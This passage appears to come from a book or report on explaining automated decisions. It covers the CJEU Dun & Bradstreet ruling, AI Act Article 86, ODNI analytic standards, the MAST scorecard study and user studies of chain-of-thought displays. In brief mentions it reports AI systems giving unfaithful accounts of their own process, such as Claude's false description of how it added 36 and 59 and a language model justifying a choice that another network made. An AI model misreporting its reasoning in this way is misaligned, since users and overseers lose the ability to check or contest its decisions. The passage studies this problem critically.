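One could judge an explanation by whether it is faithful, complete, understandable, and sufficient for the user to check or contest the decision. Few explanations meet all four criteria. The table applies them to examples from the robot, MYCIN, and the research on citations.

| Explanation | Faithful | Complete | Understandable | Sufficient to check or contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
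| Every parameter of a neural network that chose the zone | Yes | Yes | No | Only with an expert's help |
| "The image shows damage", when the decision also depended on the ground sensors | As far as it goes | No | Yes | No |
| "Without both ground sensors, no team" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for someone who doubts the sensors |
| MYCIN's rule against tetracycline for children under 8 | Yes | Yes, as to the program's steps | Yes | Only whether the child is under 8 |
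| A correct citation to a document the model did not use | No | No | Yes | Yes, as to the fact cited |

For the coordinator, the sentence about the image is worse than the list of parameters, which is useless to them but not misleading. The sentence is entirely true, but it can lead the coordinator to think that the sensor problem does not affect this zone. An engineer would also prefer the parameters, because they can use them to run the network on altered inputs.

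MYCIN's rule shows that people may need more than an account of the process. The program followed the rule exactly, and any doctor could read it, but a doctor could not argue for an exception without knowing the reason for the rule, which was missing.

The sentence about removing both sensors leaves out almost everything, but the coordinator can still learn from it what to do. The unfaithful citation is useful only for checking the conclusion.

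These cases suggest that some criteria matter more than others. An explanation should let the user check or contest the decision, and completeness matters only as far as it serves that purpose. An explanation that the user cannot understand fails, whatever its other merits. Faithfulness is essential for anything presented as the system's own reason. A supporting document, or a doctor's justification for an old rule, can still help if the display labels it as support for the conclusion.

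Every short explanation simplifies, so none is perfectly faithful. The test for omissions also works for simplifications. A simplification is excessive if it leads the user to act differently than they would with the full account.

### A refusal over ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what an explanation of an automated decision should contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

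That explanation is short and readable, but it would not explain a refusal even if it were true. Suppose a company assigns a value from 0 to 100 to each of an applicant's age, address and time at that address, averages the three, and accepts anyone whose average is at least 50. An applicant who gets 60 for age, 50 for time at the address and 10 for the address itself has an average of 40, so the company refuses her. The three weights are equal, but the low value for her address pulled the average below 50, and she cannot work this out without the values.

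The explanation CK received also seems to have been false. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information showed very good credit standing, although the actual profiling had found her not creditworthy. It apparently described a different calculation from the one that led to her refusal.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed nearly full disclosure. The company would have to reveal the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. It would also have to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify all this.

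The Court of Justice set a different standard, holding that the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it. The company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this requirement, and the company must explain the system even if it is complicated. The judges suggested that in CK's case it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. The company would also have to explain why the actual profiling gave a different result from the one it had told her about.

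The judges required faithfulness and intelligibility, and gave up completeness where it would get in the way. This seems right for someone in CK's position, but a statement of what would have changed the result needs care. In the invented example, the applicant would have passed with either a value of 40 for her address or a value of 90 for her age. "We would have accepted you if you were older" could therefore be true, but would hide the role of her address, which she might be able to show was out of date.

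The ruling also leaves CK largely dependent on the company's honesty. The Vienna court had warned that the right would be useless if no one could find out when companies gave incorrect information. An applicant cannot rerun the calculation with a different address to test what the company told her.

The Court of Justice ruled that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austria therefore could not keep a general rule that denied access whenever trade secrets were at stake. Under this procedure, an independent body can inspect a calculation that the applicant never sees. A company that gives a false explanation without claiming secrecy would not trigger the procedure, though data protection authorities have separate powers to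 demand information.

### The AI Act and the 2026 Omnibus

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act contains another right to an explanation. A guide for companies that use AI, Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, describes it as a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, and the developer must supply the necessary information in the instructions for use. CK's right under the GDPR concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas a right to know the system's "role" also fits decisions a person made with a machine's advice.

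Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left that general date unchanged, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the main rules for high-risk systems. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The Omnibus does not amend Article 86, which is in a different chapter.

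Article 86 probably has very little to apply to before December 2027, because the postponed provisions include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk and the developer's duty to supply instructions. Under the Omnibus, the Act will cover high-risk systems already in service before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, this means that someone refused credit today by an existing system cannot yet rely on Article 86, though a court might read the provisions differently. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

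### Standards for intelligence reports

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, has much more detailed rules for explaining conclusions drawn from several sources. Its *Analytic Standards* (Directive 203, 2015) applies to reports that analysts write for officials. ODNI has since made technical amendments on matters such as annual training. Like the judges in CK's case, ODNI takes the reader into account. It requires analysts to apply the standards in a way that suits each report's purpose, sources, deadline and customers.

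Directive 203 contains nine "tradecraft" standards. Under the sourcing standard, analysts should identify their sources and methods and describe anything that affects a source's quality, such as its age, its access to the facts, its motives, or the possibility of deception. ODNI strongly encourages a summary of which sources matter most to the main judgements. For the rescue robot, this summary might read, "This assessment depends mainly on two ground sensors on the same network, which an attacker could have reached," and Lyons's operator would need little else.

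However, ODNI's companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, calls for enough information for readers to judge the quality and scope of the sources "while avoiding exhaustive source listings".

The standard on uncertainty separates likelihood, which concerns the event, from confidence, which concerns the basis for the judgement, including the quality and quantity of the sources. Analysts must not state both in one sentence, because readers might confuse them. The distinction would help with the two zones that each had a 20 percent chance of an emergency, one because its sources conflicted and the other because it had only a faint sign of damage. An analyst could explain that the confidence in the two estimates differs and why.

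ODNI also defines words for probability as numerical ranges. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, "roughly even chance" 45 to 55 percent, "likely" 55 to 80 percent, and "very likely" 80 to 95 percent. The table applies these terms to the rescue robot, which should send a team when the probability is above 33 percent.

| What the coordinator knows about the ground sensors | Chance of an emergency | ODNI's term | Send a team? |
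|---|---|---|---|
| No reason to doubt them | 80 percent | On the border of "likely" and "very likely" | Yes |
| They share one detector | 57 percent | Likely | Yes |
| Each may be compromised, independently | 44 percent | Unlikely | Yes |
| Either both are compromised or neither is | 37 percent | Unlikely | Yes |
| Both are compromised | 31 percent | Unlikely | No |

Fixed terms stop readers from giving "likely" their own meanings, but they are too coarse to show where this decision reverses. They could also confuse a coordinator, who would read that an emergency is unlikely but that a team should go anyway. The display would still need the number and the threshold.

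Analysts must also separate information from assumptions and judgements. The signals from both sensors are information, the belief that the sensors were working properly is an assumption, and the conclusion that there is probably an emergency is a judgement. When an argument depends on an assumption, the analyst should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. A robot that met this standard would tell the coordinator, even without knowing about the attack, that its recommendation assumes working sensors and that the chance of an emergency falls to 31 percent if both are compromised.

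Under the standard on alternatives, analysts should assess other plausible explanations, especially when uncertainty is high or an unlikely event would have serious effects. The robot's calculation has only two hypotheses, an emergency and no emergency. An analyst would probably split "no emergency" into an ordinary false alarm and deliberate tampering with the network, because tampering needs its own response.

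ODNI's standard on logic requires analysts to state their main message clearly at the start, reason coherently from relevant information, and acknowledge significant contrary evidence. The remaining standards cover relevance to the customer, changes from earlier judgements, accuracy, and visual material.

Faithfulness is mostly missing from these standards. An analyst who reached a conclusion by a hunch and then found good evidence for it could write a report that meets the requirements for sourcing and logic. ODNI comes closest to requiring faithfulness when a judgement changes, because the analyst must then explain what new information or reasoning changed it. The omission may be acceptable for human analysts, because officials mainly want to know whether the conclusion is well supported. It is riskier for machines, because a language model can write a well-sourced argument for a choice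 that a separate neural network made.

### From nine standards to a scorecard

In 2019, a team from a public-private programme supported by ODNI and the Department of Homeland Security adapted the nine standards for AI systems, creating the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST). Designers can use MAST as a checklist, and evaluators can use it as a rating form. Each criterion is a question about the system that the evaluator answers on a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), so the total score ranges from 9 to 36.

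The original ODNI standard requires a sound argument, but the MAST question on logic is how well the system helps the user understand how it derived its results. This difference is useful because it brings back the requirement for an account of the process. However, the rater usually cannot tell whether the account is faithful, so a convincing false one could score 4.

Adding the ratings together can also hide a serious defect. The rescue robot could fail to reveal that it uses ground sensors, score 1 for sourcing, and still get 33 out of 36 by scoring 4 for everything else. A designer would do better to look at each rating separately and treat a very low one as a defect that good graphics cannot make up for.

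*Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2024) tested MAST by building two systems, each with a richer version designed to score well and a basic version designed to score badly. Each participant used only one version of one system.

The first system, Facewise, compared the photograph on a traveller's identity document with one supposedly taken at the airport, and recommended "same person" or "different people". The basic version gave only its recommendation and the document's expiry date. The richer version added a confidence figure, details of the training data, highlighted facial features, and warnings when it was uncertain. It also checked whether the document had expired or somebody had altered the photograph. The researchers recruited 152 security officers at three American airports and excluded six for very slow responses or very low accuracy,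 which left 73 with each version. The officers judged 80 pairs of faces, giving their own opinion on each pair before seeing the system's recommendation.

The second system, READIT, grouped and summarised news articles. Twenty-three intelligence analysts from the Department of Homeland Security used it to look for a terrorist plot in a fictional city, and each then wrote a 250-word report. The researchers had planted misleading articles that pointed to other plausible threats. Twelve analysts used the basic version and 11 used the richer version, which let them read the original articles as well as the summaries, showed numerical scores for how closely topics were related, and included a data sheet on the models and their possible biases.

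The participants then rated the version they had used. The table gives the average ratings, with the richer version first in each pair.

| MAST criterion | Airport officers | Intelligence analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 2.85, 2.48 | 3.27, 2.50 |
| Uncertainty | 2.85, 2.32 | 2.91, 2.42 |
| Separating results from data | 3.19, 2.15 | 3.27, 2.25 |
| Alternatives | 2.79, 2.33 | 2.91, 1.25 |
| Relevance to the user | 3.00, 2.34 | 3.18, 3.17 |
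| Logic | 2.97, 2.07 | 3.18, 2.25 |
| Change from earlier results | 2.88, 2.51 | 2.82, 1.75 |
| Accuracy | 2.82, 2.42 | 3.18, 1.92 |
| Visual information | 3.14, 2.42 | 3.09, 2.42 |
| Total | 26.5, 21.0 | 27.8, 19.9 |

All the differences in officers' ratings were statistically significant, as were those in analysts' ratings, except for uncertainty, relevance and visual information. But the ratings may partly reflect what people had just read on the form, which showed each question beside a description of the relevant feature. For the basic Facewise, the question about logic came with a statement that the system gives no information on how it determines its recommendation. Surprisingly, officers still gave this version 2.07 for logic.

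### What the richer versions changed

The next table gives the other main results, again with the richer version first. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | Airport officers | Intelligence analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, general questionnaire | 4.62, 4.18* | 5.11, 4.42 |
| Trust, questionnaire on performance, process and purpose | 4.26, 4.00 | 4.57, 3.73 |
| Perceived risk | 2.67, 3.10* | 2.55, 3.33* |
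| Credibility of the information | 4.31, 4.23 | 5.39, 4.44* |
| Average response time, in seconds | 13.3, 11.3* | 274, 214 |
| Share of face pairs judged correctly | 0.77, 0.75 | |
| Score for the written report, from 1 to 5 | | 2.82, 3.33 |

The officers with the richer version trusted it more on one questionnaire but not clearly on the other. They took about 18 percent longer to respond, and their accuracy was only 2 percentage points higher, which could be due to chance (p = 0.097). A rough calculation from the published averages gives a range of almost zero to 4 or 5 points for the true gain in accuracy.

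The analysts' result is much less certain. Their reports scored half a point lower with the richer version, but with so few people the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 1. The scoring was also imprecise, since the two researchers who marked the reports agreed on about 74 percent of them and used the lower mark for the rest. The experiment cannot show whether the extra information helped or harmed the analysts' work.

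The study also cannot show which information mattered, because all the features changed together. If the officers' trust rose because of the check for altered photographs, they were responding to an extra function of the system, not to an explanation. The effect of showing only the sources or only the logic remains unknown.

Some features also fitted their criteria poorly. One MAST criterion is how well a system distinguishes its results from the underlying data. Salehi and colleagues met this criterion in Facewise with a feature that distinguished valid documents from expired or altered ones. That is a different sense of "distinguish", yet this feature produced the largest difference in the officers' ratings. An evaluator who saw only the high score would believe that Facewise clearly separated its results from the underlying data.

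The explanations for uncertainty, alternatives, logic and accuracy also relied on Facewise's confidence figure or the calculation behind it. Facewise measured the mathematical distance between two photographs, compared it with a preset threshold, scaled the difference, and converted the result to a probability with the standard normal curve. If the threshold is 1.0, the distance is 0.8 and the scaling unit is 0.2, the pair is one unit inside the threshold and the confidence is 84 percent. The "alternatives" were the probabilities that the faces matched or did not match, and the "logic" was that the system chose the higher one.

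An officer could learn from this how far a pair was from the threshold, but not why the network rated the faces as similar. The 84 percent figure also does not mean that 84 percent of such recommendations are right. The algorithm was about 95 percent accurate in its original tests but only about 56 percent accurate on the difficult images. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2023), reports around 60 percent accuracy on those images, and reports that only users of the richer version could look up the algorithm's performance.

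At least half the pairs in the experiment were difficult. If exactly half were, the algorithm alone would have judged roughly 76 to 78 percent of the pairs correctly, about as many as the officers did with its help. Because the officers gave their own opinion first, the researchers could have counted how often the system led them to correct a mistake or abandon a right answer, but the published results include only overall accuracy.

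Salehi and colleagues also found that people who gave a system higher MAST ratings tended to trust it more. The total MAST rating accounted for 31 percent of the variation in the officers' general trust and 58 percent of the variation in the analysts'. But the same people supplied both sets of ratings in one sitting after using the system, so how much they liked it probably affected both. A stronger test would have one group rate each system with MAST and another group report their trust in it.

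The correlation also does not show that the trust was deserved. Both versions of Facewise used the same algorithm, so better recommendations cannot explain why officers trusted the richer version more. Their greater trust might still have been justified if the warnings helped them see when to overrule the system, but Salehi and colleagues did not examine whether trust matched performance. They accept that the link between MAST ratings and trustworthiness is an open question. They used MAST both to design the versions and to evaluate them, and defend this by noting that the participants had no part in the design. This addresses the concern about self-serving ratings, but it does not show that a good score makes a system easier to check or contest.

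The officers scored 4.68 with the richer version and 4.52 with the basic one on the part of the second trust questionnaire about the system's process. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.472), although they had rated the richer version far higher for logic. The analysts may have had trouble understanding the explanation. READIT's richer version displayed topics as bubbles, and people in a pilot study thought larger bubbles meant more important topics, when they only meant more frequent ones. Salehi and colleagues added a clarification to the training video but did not test whether the analysts understood it.

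## Whether users understand the system better

The airport officers who used Facewise rated how well it explained its results, but their ratings do not measure whether they understood the system. A researcher who wants to test understanding has to set a task that people can do only if they understand the system. Four kinds of task are common, and each could be put to the rescue coordinator as a question.

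| What the task measures | Question to the coordinator | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | The image shows damage and one ground sensor signals. Will the robot recommend a team? | Yes. The chance of an emergency is 57 percent, and the threshold is 33 percent |
| Saying what would change the output | All three sources point to an emergency. Would the robot still recommend a team without the two ground sensors? | No. The chance would fall to 31 percent |
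| Keeping track during the work | With the screen hidden, how many of the five marked zones depend on the ground sensors? | Two |
| Locating an error | Sensor B only repeats sensor A. Which line in the column of weights is wrong? | The line that adds 1.58 bits for sensor B |

The hidden screen comes from research on pilots, in which experimenters pause a simulation, blank the displays and ask what is going on.

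People can sometimes predict a system's decisions correctly without understanding the system. If the robot recommends a team for most zones, a coordinator who always answers "yes" will usually be right. Someone who is good at judging zones will also predict a good robot well. Cases where the system makes a mistake are therefore the most informative, because only someone who understands the system would have reason to expect the mistake.

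### Feeling that one understands

Asking users whether they understand a system would be much easier than testing them, but their answers are unreliable. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts a 2002 study by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, in which people felt they knew how things like bicycles and zippers work until they were asked for a detailed explanation, and then became much less confident. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the American defence research agency DARPA, discusses this "illusion of explanatory depth" among the ways people fail to understand explanations.

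The illusion extends to explanations of AI. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes research in which people rated their understanding of a system lower once they had to apply it. By contrast, in another study in the survey, explanations of a model with visible workings improved people's tested understanding but did not significantly change how well they felt they understood the model.

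Self-ratings have some value. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants best understood the explicit content of the explanations they found easy. But, as the paper's subtitle indicates, people over-interpret what an explanation leaves unspecified. A coordinator might correctly understand that the robot uses satellite images but wrongly assume that it checks their dates, and asking "Was this clear?" would not reveal the mistake.

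### Predicting apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiments on whether people can predict a model's output. In four online experiments, 3,800 people estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with a statistical model's help. Some participants saw a model that used two facts about each apartment, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others saw one that used eight. Half of each group could see the formula, and the rest saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for almost every apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from the presentation.

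The two-input formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. After practising on ten apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for new ones. Those who could see the two-input formula came closest, and the result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices a tenth as high. In a pilot study, people with this formula also gave price estimates close to the model's before they saw its prediction, apparently because they had learned the formula and were applying it.

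People who saw the eight-input formula were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, even compared with people who saw no formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but they found the same result in both experiments that measured these guesses. Showing people a model therefore seems to help them predict it only if they can do the arithmetic.

The study also included apartments that the model priced badly, such as an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Because the formula does not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, it priced this apartment $700,000 higher than it would have priced one of the same size with one bathroom. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than those who could not. Participants who saw the formula were also less accurate on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms,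 where people with no model did best.

The other participants may have noticed the mistake better partly because they misunderstood the model. They assumed that it would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed that it would predict a lower price than it did. That guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate, and may have pulled the estimate down towards a sensible figure.

The researchers arrived at this idea after their third experiment, designed to measure how far people revise their own estimates after seeing the model's. Participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. The researchers designed a fourth experiment to find out why. This time participants did not have to guess the model's prediction, so no earlier guess could influence them. The disadvantage returned, but it essentially disappeared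 for participants who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula overloaded people with information, which made them overlook the odd layout. The warning's effect fits this account, but the fourth experiment used only the two-input formula, which doesn't contain much information. People may instead have accepted the price because they could see that the arithmetic was right. A rescue coordinator could make the same mistake by checking that the column of weights adds up without noticing that the satellite image was taken before the disaster.

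Later studies have had mixed results. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* reports that Wang and Yin found improvements in people's tested understanding when explanations scored the importance of each input or stated what would have changed the output. But the survey also found that researchers disagree about whether visible models lead to better understanding than opaque ones. The gains that Nyberg and colleagues found with Bayesian networks did not extend to questions that required a further inference.

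### Finding a mistake in a worked solution

Users of language models usually see a written solution instead of a formula. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the layout of a solution affects how well people find mistakes in it. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. One problem is to find the area in square feet of a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The floor measures 5 feet by 10 feet, so its area is 50 square feet. A solution might contain a mistake in converting inches to feet.

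The researchers recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and excluded four whose response times suggested guessing or distraction. Each of the remaining 125 checked ten solutions in one of four formats, saying whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong. The first format was ordinary text. The second highlighted the steps and showed them one at a time, the third presented them as lines of pseudo-code, and the fourth was a graph with arrows from the given quantities to the result.

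| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5 percent | 66.1 percent | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6 percent | 79.3 percent | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5 percent | 80.1 percent | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6 percent | 85.2 percent | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. The differences among the three could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that a graph is better than highlighted steps. Participants with the graph were the most satisfied, those with pseudo-code found it the most engaging, and those with highlighted steps were the most willing to study that way in future.

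The time savings are less certain than the accuracy gains. None of the differences in response time between pairs of formats was statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues also report the same test statistic for judging solutions, locating errors and response time. Three different measures are unlikely to give identical results, so at least two of these figures are probably misprints.

The mix of solutions makes the first column hard to interpret. Each participant saw nine wrong solutions and one right one, because the researchers wanted to include nine types of error without tiring people. Someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90 percent, more than the average for any format. The interactive formats might therefore have made people more likely to call any solution wrong without making them better at spotting errors. The results for locating the error are better evidence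 of an improvement, because each solution had between four and seven steps and someone guessing would usually have picked a step that didn't contain the error.

Even so, most of the improvement may have come from features other than the graphs or pseudo-code. The interactive versions also kept the problem in view beside the solution, summarised the given quantities and kept each quantity in the same colour throughout. Plain text had none of these aids. A simple summary of the numbers might have produced much of the gain.

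The errors also came from an existing set of deliberately faulty solutions, so participants were not looking for mistakes a model had made on its own. Because undergraduates can solve school problems, they could find a wrong step by doing the calculation themselves. This is a useful way to check an answer, but it requires no knowledge of how the model produced it. Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 would pass such a check in any format.

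### Reasoning adapted to the reader

Two other studies from 2026 suggest that more structure does not always help. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 answer the same questions in six formats and planted a mistake in some of the answers. Fifty people looked for the mistakes and said which format they preferred overall.

| Format | Preferred by | False alarms on correct solutions | Planted error located |
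|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6 percent | 12.5 percent | 60.0 percent |
| Plain steps | 22 percent | 7.7 percent | 95.5 percent |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 0 percent | 12.5 percent | 73.2 percent |
| Plan, then solution | 26 percent | 19.2 percent | 57.1 percent |
| A series of smaller problems | 22 percent | 20.8 percent | 90.5 percent |
| General template, then solution | 14 percent | 17.4 percent | 52.2 percent |

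Plain steps gave the best results, although more people preferred a plan followed by a solution. Participants most often chose the series of smaller problems as the format that made errors easiest to locate, but it produced the most false alarms.

These differences are less reliable than they look. In this part of the study, each person judged each format once, and the solution was sometimes correct and sometimes altered, so the gap between 7.7 and 20.8 percent is probably the difference between two false alarms and five. For questions about facts, the researchers could plant errors in only two of the formats, so the last column also compares somewhat different tasks. The large gaps in that column, such as 95.5 against 57.1 percent, are harder to dismiss.

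Participants also answered questions about the structure of each solution, such as which step led most directly to the answer, and they often disagreed. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement, the formats ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, with the template lowest. A format can therefore show readers the parts of a solution without making clear which part matters. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found that readers start looking for mistakes in different places. Some participants examined the model's plan, others its key assumptions, and others any repetition that suggested difficulty. They also struggled to connect premises with conclusions when the model corrected itself.

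Lim and colleagues do not directly contradict Zhou and colleagues, because Zhou's team took one solution and added colours, a summary and buttons, whereas Lim's team asked the model to write a different kind of solution. The navigation aids may help even if elaborate reasoning does not.

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tried both at once. A model wrote self-contained steps, each with its goal, premises and result. Users could click on a step to see which others it depended on, and could correct a mistake and have the model continue from there. Eighty people checked four school mathematics problems, two that the model had solved and two that it had got wrong by itself. Of these people, 37 used the new design and 43 read ordinary steps.

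On a scale from 1 to 7, users of the new design rated it 6.09 for ease of use and 5.83 for usefulness, while the group given ordinary steps rated those 5.69 and 5.43. Both differences were statistically significant. But users of the new design judged 62 percent of the solutions correctly, compared with 68 percent for the other group. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the design made people better at the task. Schröppel suggests that the length of the new solutions, about three times that of ordinary ones, cancelled out the benefits of their structure.

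Accuracy was low in both groups, given that guessing would yield 50 percent with two right and two wrong solutions. According to Schröppel's figures, 24 of the 37 people with the new design and 19 of the 43 with ordinary steps never recognised a mistake. The participants differ from Zhou's undergraduates, so the two studies are not directly comparable, but a model's own mistakes may well be harder to spot than planted ones.

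*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) displayed a model's reasoning as a tree that users could edit. The 16 participants said they made better sense of the reasoning and were more aware of its assumptions. Schröppel's users also gave good ratings to the design they used, so treating such reports as evidence of understanding would be unwise.

### Reasoning that helps the model and reasoning that helps people

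People may also struggle with a model's reasoning because developers choose it to make the model more accurate, not to make it easy to follow. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, tested whether the same text can achieve both. They trained four small language models on questions about which events happened at the same time, and varied the written reasoning in the training examples. Some examples contained the original reasoning of the much larger model DeepSeek-R1. Others contained a summary of that reasoning, an explanation written afterwards, or a short correct derivation generated by an ordinary program.

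Training on R1's original reasoning gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models. The researchers then showed each kind of reasoning to 25 people, 100 in all, who rated it and the effort it took. The table gives some of their ratings; higher numbers are better in the two middle columns and worse in the last two.

| Reasoning | "I understood the reasoning" | "I could follow each step" | Mental demand | Frustration |
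|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1's original reasoning | 3.46 | 3.46 | 4.65 | 4.58 |
| Summary | 4.55 | 4.54 | 2.87 | 2.04 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.27 | 4.28 | 2.92 | 2.42 |
| Program's derivation | 4.56 | 4.84 | 2.31 | 2.42 |

The reasoning that helped the models most was therefore the reasoning people found hardest to follow. The program's derivations received the best ratings for clarity but gave the models little help. However, all these figures are self-ratings, and Bhambri and colleagues did not test whether readers of the derivations could predict anything or find a mistake. One of their scales, "faithfulness", measures whether the reasoning has gaps and agrees with the facts in the question, not whether it describes how the model reached its answer.

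They recommend using one text for the model and a separate explanation for the user. This would spare users a frustrating read, but they could end up knowing less about how the model reached its answer, for example if R1's reasoning mentions a misleading hint and the explanation leaves it out.

A user who finds a mistake in a model's reasoning can't assume that its answer is wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) studied a model trained only on valid solutions to school mathematics problems. On the hardest problems, 31.6 percent of its correct answers came with invalid reasoning, so a user who rejected every answer with a faulty step would reject many correct ones.

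### Which sentences influenced the next

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, came closer to testing whether people understand the process that produces such a text. They took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written about 15 school mathematics problems. To find out whether an earlier sentence had influenced a later one, they deleted only the earlier sentence and had the model write the later one again. If the later sentence's meaning changed substantially, the earlier sentence had influenced it.

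Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. For each question, they looked at one sentence the model had written and chose which of four earlier sentences it had needed to write that one. They also saw the beginning of what the model wrote when the needed sentence was removed. They chose correctly 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing, and nobody reached 50 percent. A scientific background, a higher degree, frequent use of AI and more time on a question made no significant difference. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40 percent of the time.

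One example shows why the task is hard. The model has to work out how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that remark the model starts to write about what it should find first. Most readers would instead look for the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint.

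This example also shows two limits of the test. The question still gave the length of a sprint, so the model could do without the sentence that repeated it, just as the robot can do without one of two duplicate sensors. A reader who chose that sentence would have wrongly predicted the effect of deleting it, even though the model did need the sprint length. The second limit is that Levy and colleagues measured influence on the next sentence, whereas most users care about influence on the answer. A model that begins its next sentence differently may still reach 540 metres.

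The results also depended heavily on the model. Participants were right 37.8 percent of the time about DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9 percent about Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing. People reading Qwen's text apparently had a consistent but wrong idea of how it worked. The low average is therefore good evidence that readers cannot reliably work out how models produce such text, but not that all models are equally hard to understand.

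### Which kinds of understanding improve, and for whom

Users most clearly get better at predicting a simple model. People recruited online learned a two-input formula from a short description and ten practice cases, well enough to apply it to new apartments. The robot's column of weights is much more like that formula than like a page of generated reasoning, so a coordinator could probably learn to predict the robot's decisions from it, though nobody has tested this. The coordinator would still need a warning about unusual inputs, because the people who predicted the apartment model best were not the ones who noticed its worst mistakes.

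For written reasoning, the evidence supports a narrower benefit. Students find planted mistakes more often when the reasoning is laid out well, but a more structured presentation did not measurably help people of more varied backgrounds find a model's own mistakes. Evidence that written reasoning helps people predict what would change a language model's output is even scarcer, and readers in Levy's study with more education or AI experience did no better.

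None of these experiments followed people who work with one system every day, a gap Lyons warned about. Practice with feedback may matter more than education. Participants in the first apartment experiments got such feedback before the test, when they saw the model's prediction and the true price for ten apartments, but readers of a chain of thought rarely find out which sentences affected the answer.

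## When explanations add workload and when they do not

Even a clear explanation takes time to read and to connect with the map, the radio messages and everything else the user is following. It can also save the time the user would have spent working out the system's reasons. An explanation adds to workload when it takes more time than it saves.

Suppose each of the rescue robot's recommendations comes with a reason that takes 5 seconds to read. Without the reasons, the coordinator checks the sensor log and the satellite image for one recommendation in four. Each check takes 40 seconds, or an average of 10 seconds per recommendation. If the reasons make these checks unnecessary, they save a net 5 seconds per recommendation. A coordinator who never checked would lose 5 seconds each time. The reasons may still be worth reading, but only if they improve the coordinator's decisions.

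The added workload also depends on the number of recommendations. If a dozen vehicles each made one recommendation a minute, reading the reasons would take the whole minute.

### What each measure of workload captures

Researchers most often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they performed. In the full version, they also compare the six items in pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, so an item that someone chooses five times gets a weight of 5/15.

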